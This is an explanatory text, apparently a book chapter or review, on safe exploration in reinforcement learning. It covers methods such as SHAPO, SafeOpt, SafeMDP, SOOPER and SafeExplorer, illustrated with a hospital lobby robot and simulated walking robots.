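Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, used two Safety Gym tasks to test a way to make constrained methods more cautious where the agent has little data. They take it as a sign of model uncertainty when a tiny change to the policy would greatly worsen its results. Their method finds the small change that would do the most damage, calculates how to improve the damaged policy, and applies that improvement to the original one.

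This changes how strongly the agent learns from rare actions. Mani and colleagues analyse a simple policy that picks actions from a bell curve. In the table, an action at distance 1 is one standard deviation from the policy's usual choice, and each outcome is 10 points better or worse than average.

| Action | Size of ordinary update | Size of SHAPO update |
|---|---|---|
| Distance 1, bad outcome | 10 | 9.9 |
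| Distance 1, good outcome | 10 | 9.9 |
| Distance 3, bad outcome | 30 | 39 |
| Distance 3, good outcome | 30 | 22.9 |

The agent reacts 30 per cent more strongly to a rare action that turns out badly and 24 per cent less strongly to one that turns out well. This should make it safer in unfamiliar situations, but it could also strengthen the hot stove effect. A robot that tried a fast corridor once and met no one would learn less from that than it would with an ordinary update.

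The experiments suggest this did not hold the agents back. Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to four constrained methods, including CPO and the PID method. They trained each combination five times, for 10 million steps on the Safety Gym tasks, with a cost limit of 10. They also trained two simulated walking robots for 5 million steps, counting every fall as a violation. SHAPO improved safety, return or both on every task. It also lowered the cost of the worst episodes, while the ordinary methods mainly lowered the average. Adding SHAPO to the PID method increased training time on one task from 85 to 100 minutes.

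Part of the improvement may come from tuning, because Mani and colleagues searched for good values of SHAPO's two settings but ran the original methods with settings that others had already optimised. Applying a similar idea only to the network that estimates returns did not make exploration safer, and sometimes raised the cost. The benefit therefore depends on making the policy's updates pessimistic.

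They also varied the initial value of λ in the PID method, which affects the balance between return and cost. An agent that starts with λ at zero receives no penalty for collisions until λ rises. A high initial value discourages collisions sooner but may make the agent overly cautious before it has learned the task. Under the ordinary Lagrangian rule in the earlier example, an initial λ of 10 would take 20 updates to reach zero even if the cost were 15 from the start. SHAPO gave a better combination of return and cost at every initial value they tried, so it did more than make the agents cautious.

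The agent can become more pessimistic as it learns. Mani and colleagues interpret the size of the damaging change as a level of pessimism, with the agent preparing for a result near the bottom of the range it considers plausible. With the size fixed at 0.0001, their most common setting, their formula puts this result at the 33rd percentile after 1,000 steps, the 8th after 10,000, and far below the 1st after 100,000. These figures exaggerate the change, because consecutive steps are too similar to count as independent data. But the direction is still the opposite of that in Kahn and colleagues' method, in which caution fades as data accumulate.

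Mani and colleagues defend the fixed size by arguing that strong pessimism at the start would suppress exploration. They tried holding the percentile constant instead, which makes the damaging change smaller as data accumulate. This also improved on the PID method, and the 1st and 40th percentiles both worked well. If such different levels of pessimism give similar results, the percentile is probably a poor guide to how cautious the agent needs to be.

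## Exploring only where a safe return is known

A constrained agent may exceed its collision limit many times before learning to stay within it. Other methods start from behaviour the designer already trusts and let the robot try something new only when its data show the step is safe. These methods deliberately make the robot cautious at first. As it learns, it expands its *safe set*, the states and actions for which it has good evidence of safety.

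### Being able to get back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, defined safety as being able to return. Most exploration methods assumed that an agent could get from any state to any other, so no mistake was permanent. That assumption fails for a helicopter, which can't fly back after a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel required that an agent recalled at a random moment could get home with probability at least δ, which the designer chooses.

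The agent has to know which way leads back, not just that one exists. Suppose the lobby robot can enter a courtyard through a one-way door. The courtyard has two other doors, which the robot cannot tell apart. One leads back to the lobby and the other to a stairwell where the robot would get stuck. A route back exists, but any plan the robot makes has only a 50 per cent chance of working.

Planning with an average of the possibilities can hide this danger. Suppose an automatic door either always opens for the robot or never does, and the two are equally likely. A robot that planned with the average would treat each attempt as a separate 50 per cent chance and calculate a 99.9 per cent chance of getting through within ten tries. Its real chance is 50 per cent, because a door that doesn't open on the first try never will.

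Deciding whether any policy meets the requirement is *NP-hard*, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore used a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. This condition guarantees the chosen δ but also rules out some moves that are safe enough. In one small test, the method overestimated the probability of getting stuck by a factor of two.

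In a simulated test of the method, a rover explored a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and be unable to get out. The test measured how much the rover's map of the terrain improved.

| Required probability of being able to return | Information gained about the terrain |
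|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover with a 98 per cent requirement based on the average of the possibilities did just as badly. Among the rovers with a proper requirement, the most cautious learned about a fifth as much as the least cautious. Safety therefore helped learning only up to a point, after which more of it slowed learning. The rovers also started with a height map made from orbit, so part of their safety came from data they did not have to collect.

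A lobby robot could knock over a patient and still return to where it started, so the ability to return does not by itself prevent collisions. Moldovan and Abbeel note that their framework can also limit the probability of leaving a set of states and actions that the designer has marked as safe.

### Certifying the next speed

In 2015, Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, which tunes a setting such as a speed by trying only values that earlier measurements show to be safe. Suppose the lobby robot repeatedly brakes for a post from the same distance. Its *clearance* is the gap left when it stops, and a clearance below zero means a collision.

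At 0.5 metres per second, the robot measures a clearance of 0.6 metres with an error of up to 0.1, so the true clearance is at least 0.5 metres. The designer also assumes that clearance falls by at most 1 metre for each extra metre per second. Even in the worst case, the robot would have to go 0.5 metres per second faster to use up its guaranteed clearance, so it can certify speeds up to 1.0. In general, a measured clearance m at speed v, with error e, certifies speeds up to

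v + (m − e)/L

where L is the fastest rate at which clearance could fall, here 1. The robot then tries its new top speed, measures again and repeats. In the table, the measured clearance actually falls by 0.6 metres for each extra metre per second.

| Speed tried | Measured clearance | Guaranteed clearance | New certified speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 m/s | 0.60 m | 0.50 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 1.00 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.20 m | 1.20 m/s |
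| 1.20 m/s | 0.18 m | 0.08 m | 1.28 m/s |
| 1.28 m/s | 0.13 m | 0.03 m | 1.31 m/s |

The robot speeds up in ever smaller steps and levels off at about 1.33 metres per second, where the measured clearance is no larger than the error. It could stop in time from any speed up to 1.5 metres per second, but it stays below that limit because of the error in its sensor. If it averaged 25 independent measurements at each speed, the error would fall to about 0.02 metres and the final speed would rise to about 1.47 metres per second.

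SafeOpt gets its estimates and error margins from a Gaussian process, which here models how clearance varies with speed. According to *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), methods of this kind have worked on real systems but can tune only a few parameters. They also typically ignore how each action affects the situation in which the robot chooses the next one.

### From one setting to a whole route

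Turchetta and colleagues added the requirement that the agent be able to return safely in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016). Their method, SafeMDP, estimates the safety of unvisited states from measurements of nearby states. A state that looks safe may still lie beyond an unsafe one or leave the agent with no safe action. The agent therefore enters a new state only if the state looks safe and the agent can both reach it and return from it safely.

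The program finds the states that have a way back by starting with a group of trusted states. It adds every safe state from which one action leads into the group, then repeats this with the larger group. Suppose the lobby is trusted, and the robot can drive from the café to the lobby and from the terrace to the café. The program adds the café in one round and the terrace in the next. It never adds a garden at the bottom of a step, because the robot could drive down the step but not back up.

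In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues extended safe sets to continuous motion with a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that falls as the system settles, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. If this quantity falls under every model of the system that still fits the data, the robot cannot drift out of the safe set. More data rule out more models, so the robot can certify a larger safe set.

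Wendl and colleagues point out that this method needs someone to reset the system at every time step and divides the state space into small cells. With 100 intervals for each quantity, a robot's two position coordinates, heading and speed alone require 100 million cells. Adding one person's position raises that to a trillion.

### How far a safe set can grow

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, ask how large a safe set can become. Their model of the world lists every state that might follow each action, without giving probabilities. A *feasible zone* is a set of states and actions in which no state breaks a constraint and every state that might come next also has an action in the zone. A robot inside the zone therefore always has a safe action available.

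Their method, SEE, alternates between finding the largest feasible zone under the current model and using data from that zone to improve the model. The data rule out some of the listed outcomes, which can establish that more actions are safe. Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks. The process ends at what they call the equilibrium of safe exploration, when the model allows no larger zone and the zone provides no data that would improve the model.

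The robot can collect data only inside the zone, so the zone can grow only if those data also show that something outside it is safe. Yang and colleagues prove that this requires assuming that similar actions in similar states have similar results. In the braking example, a robot without a value for L could not use a measurement at 0.5 metres per second to certify any higher speed, even 0.6.

On classic control tasks, the method expanded its zones without violating a constraint and reached equilibrium within a few iterations. The proofs cover only systems in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. They also require an initial model whose list of possible outcomes for each action includes the true one. A designer who knows little has to list many possible outcomes, which makes the first zone small or empty. Some uncertainty can remain at equilibrium, so the trained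 robot may avoid places that are safe.

### When the assumptions are wrong

If L is too small, the robot can certify a speed that causes a crash. Suppose clearance falls by 2 metres for each extra metre per second, but the designer assumes it falls by 1. After the measurement at 0.5 metres per second, the robot certifies 1.0 metres per second, a speed at which it needs 0.4 metres more than the available distance to stop. With the correct value, it would certify only 0.75. Yang and colleagues similarly warn that their constant must be at least as large as the true one, or the program may rule out the true outcome.

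If L is too large, the robot learns slowly. With L at 5, the robot in the table needs 15 rounds of measurement instead of two to certify 1.2 metres per second. It can also get stuck if its motor controller offers only steps of 0.1 metres per second. It goes from 0.5 to 0.6 and then certifies speeds only up to 0.69, so it cannot test 0.7 and stays at 0.6 until it has a better measurement.

Starting with too little information can have the same effect. If the error at 0.5 metres per second were 0.6 metres, the guaranteed clearance would be zero and the robot could never go faster. Yang and colleagues also note that a system may have several separate safe regions, and that exploration will probably cover only the one it starts in. A lobby robot that starts in the east wing may never enter an equally safe west wing if it cannot certify that the hall between them is safe.

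Moving people make both the smoothness assumption and the starting point less reliable. If a robot passes the coffee stand at 0.5 metres per second and then at 0.6, its clearance from the post hardly changes. But its clearance from a woman beside the post may drop from a metre to nothing because she has decided to leave, and no useful value of L accounts for such a change.

A designer could instead assume the worst, that she might walk in any direction at 1.5 metres per second. A robot moving at 1 metre per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared takes one second and half a metre to stop. She could cover 1.5 metres in that time, so the robot would have to stay 2 metres from everyone in front of it. It would need about 0.9 metres at 0.5 metres per second and about 0.3 metres at 0.2 metres per second, so it would creep whenever the lobby was busy. This caution comes from inherent randomness,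 so the robot can reduce it only by accepting some risk, as Fisac and colleagues' planner did with its 1 per cent limit.

### When a backup policy takes over

A robot can explore without certifying every action in advance if something reliable can return it to safety. The learning policy drives most of the time, and a trusted *backup policy* takes over when the risk gets too high. A *safety filter* adjusts individual actions, for example by lowering a speed command near an obstacle. Yang and colleagues observe that designers usually make the constraints in such filters too restrictive, which makes policies overly conservative.

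A *safety critic* is a learned estimate of how likely an action is to lead to a collision, now or later. Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al., 2021) trains a safety critic and switches control to a recovery policy when the estimated risk crosses a threshold. If the threshold is 10 per cent and the critic estimates a 12 per cent risk for passing a visitor at full speed, the recovery policy takes over and might brake.

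In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2021), Bharadhwaj and colleagues deliberately trained the critic to overestimate risk. If an action's estimated risk exceeds the threshold, the agent draws another action from its policy. If the critic doubles every risk, for example, an action with a true risk of 6 per cent fails the 10 per cent threshold, so the agent rejects some actions that were safe enough. But the critic would also have to make a much larger error in the other direction to let a dangerous action through.

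A critic, like any collision predictor, needs data about dangerous situations. Yang and colleagues note that Recovery RL depends heavily on how much its previously collected data cover, and such data are often scarce where safety matters most. Someone also has to collect examples of collisions and near misses before the robot starts work, so part of the danger moves to that earlier stage.

### A conservative policy as the backup

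Wendl and colleagues start from a policy that is safe but performs poorly, trained in a simulator or on old data. Their method, SOOPER, lets a new policy drive and returns to the old one before the expected cost of an episode can exceed a limit d. Leaving out discounting, the new policy may take an action only if

cost so far + pessimistic cost of taking the action and then following the old policy < d

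The pessimistic cost is the model's predicted cost plus a penalty for its uncertainty at each step. Suppose the limit is 1 and the robot has already used 0.3. A turn into an unfamiliar corridor has a predicted cost of 0.2 and an uncertainty penalty of 0.6. That brings the total to 1.1, so the old policy takes over. More data on the corridor might lower the penalty to 0.3. The total would then be 0.8, and the new policy could make the turn.

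The new policy practises inside the learned model, where it can try unsafe actions without hurting anyone. An imagined episode ends when the old policy would take over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of what the old policy would go on to earn. If that estimate is 40 points and a route that never triggers the takeover would earn 70, the agent learns to take that route.

Earlier methods of this type left the final reward for the designer to set. If the designer chose −100 instead of 40, the agent would keep well away from any situation that might cause a takeover. SOOPER's estimate avoids this excess caution. The agent also earns a bonus for visiting states where its model is uncertain, so it keeps collecting data that widen its options. SOOPER explores and pursues the task at the same time, whereas ActSafe, the method from As and colleagues, first explores without regard to reward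 and then pursues the task.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also limit the *cumulative regret*, which is how much less reward the robot earns over all N training episodes than the best safe policy would have. The regret grows no faster than

Γ^(7/2) × √N

where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the system. If Γ were constant, 100 times as many episodes would cut the average shortfall per episode to a tenth. But Γ also grows with the amount of data, and the formula guarantees improvement only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N. It may not do so for a complicated system.

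The proof of safety assumes that the old policy stays within the limit under every model the designer initially considers possible, and that one of those models is correct. It also assumes smooth motion and random disturbances that follow a bell curve. If the designer trained the old policy in a simulator with dry floors and the hospital floor is wet from mopping, all of the models may be wrong, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

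In the experiments, the researchers trained the old policy in simulations that differed from the test conditions, then continued training under the test conditions. Across five tasks, with five runs each, SOOPER stayed within its limits throughout and performed at least as well as any other method that did the same. The researchers judged safety by the highest cost at any point in training, so a low average could not hide periods of high cost.

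They also trained a fast remote-controlled car on a real track, where it had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The old policy came from a simulator. In five runs, the car stayed within its cost limit throughout training and ended up earning about twice the old policy's reward. This is better evidence than a simulation alone that a robot can learn safely without remaining overly cautious, although the obstacles did not move.

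The car started with a safe policy from a simulator. In another experiment, the starting policy came from 2 million recorded steps of a simulated robot. SOOPER avoids much of the trade-off between safety during learning and final performance, but only if the designer already has a safe policy to start from.

### How a backup distorts learning

Suppose a policy chooses full speed towards a visitor, but the backup applies the brakes and nobody gets hurt. If the training program records full speed as the action that led to this outcome, it credits a dangerous choice with the safe result of the braking.

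*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) explains that Recovery RL deliberately records actions this way. Its learning algorithm treats the recovery policy as part of the environment, so the records are consistent as long as the recovery policy stays in place. The same records bias *on-policy* algorithms, which assume that the current policy chose every action in the data. A common correction weights each action by how likely each policy was to choose it. This correction fails when the recovery policy always picks the same action in a given state, because that policy then has no spread of probabilities to compare.

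SafeExplorer skips the recovery policy's steps when it adjusts the main policy, but still credits the main policy's earlier choices with the rewards that followed from them. If the recovery policy controlled 20 of 100 steps, SafeExplorer adjusts the main policy's choices only on the other 80. Changing the main policy does not change how the recovery policy acts in a given state, so this method gives an unbiased estimate of how to improve the two policies as a pair.

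A main policy that works best with a backup may be dangerous without it. Suppose a robot gains 3 points by rushing around a blind corner, and someone is behind the corner one time in ten. If the backup always brakes in time and loses 1 point each time it brakes, rushing gains 2.9 points on average. Without the backup, rushing loses 7 points on average if the collision penalty is 100. The main policy trained with the backup learns to rush, so the robot would be dangerous if a hospital later removed the backup.

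Daneshmand and colleagues show that the two returns get closer as the main policy, running alone, spends a smaller share of its time outside the safe region. With a discount factor of 0.99, their formula is informative only if that share is below 1 per cent. They treat the recovery policy as a permanent part of the robot.

### Fewer falls in training

SafeExplorer was tested on three simulated walking robots: HalfCheetah, which moves in two dimensions, the four-legged Ant, and a model of the Unitree Go1, a real four-legged robot. The danger in these tests was falling rather than collision. A recovery policy took over when the robot's height or tilt left a safe region around its normal posture. This region grew at a fixed rate during training, regardless of what the robot had learned, so it was not a safe set in SafeOpt's sense.

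SafeExplorer also trains the main policy to imitate the recovery policy's successful recoveries. The baseline was PPO, a standard on-policy algorithm, without a recovery policy. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in training, PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Falls in training, SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |
| Reduction | 255-fold | 43-fold | 21-fold |
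| Earlier falls while training the recovery policy | 168 | 17,723 | 5,469 |
| Reduction with those falls included | 21-fold | 2.0-fold | 2.8-fold |

SafeExplorer was safer than PPO and matched or exceeded its final reward on all three robots. On Ant, it scored 2,698 against PPO's 259, perhaps partly because a fall ends the episode, so a robot that falls constantly gets little practice at walking.

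Most of the safety came from the recovery policy, but training that policy had already caused many falls. On Ant, it caused about 20 times as many as SafeExplorer's own training did. A designer can spread these early falls over many training runs by reusing one recovery policy. If 40 runs shared it, the overall reductions in falls would be 200-fold, 29-fold and 18-fold. The robots could also do their early training in simulation or in a protective rig, where falls do less harm.

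On HalfCheetah, agents trained with two constrained methods that lack a recovery policy fell about as rarely as SafeExplorer's, averaging 17 and 9 falls, but earned about 30 per cent less reward. On Go1, one of these methods led to more falls than PPO. A version of Recovery RL led to 51,987 falls on Ant, more than PPO, which has no recovery policy. But Daneshmand and colleagues had moved Recovery RL's record-keeping into an on-policy algorithm and left out its safety critic, so this result does not show how the original would have performed.

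Correcting the bias was not enough by itself, and the version with only that change earned less reward on HalfCheetah than any other. On Ant, the selective imitation mattered most. The recovery policy was unreliable there. In one run of each version, it prevented a fall in 91 per cent of takeovers with the imitation and 70 per cent without it. The imitation seems to have kept the main policy in situations where the recovery policy could still help.

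The Ant policy kept its high reward when tested without the recovery policy after training, and it fell 90 times, compared with 939 for PPO. By then it no longer needed the recovery policy. The Go1 policy still needed it on about 5 per cent of steps at the end of training and received less reward without it.

A poor recovery policy can be worse than none. On another simulated walker, weak recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as PPO and kept the robot from learning its task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing a recovery policy beforehand on states from which the robot would otherwise fall, because its score in its own training did not predict how well it worked as a backup.

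The experiments also took far more practice than a real robot could easily get. In real time, SafeExplorer's training would have taken about 111 hours each on HalfCheetah and Ant and 44 hours on Go1, and the recovery policies needed another 28 to 69 hours. A lobby robot's recovery policy would have to practise near misses with people, which a designer could stage only in a simulator or with dummies. Its performance would then depend on how closely the simulated people or dummies resembled real visitors.
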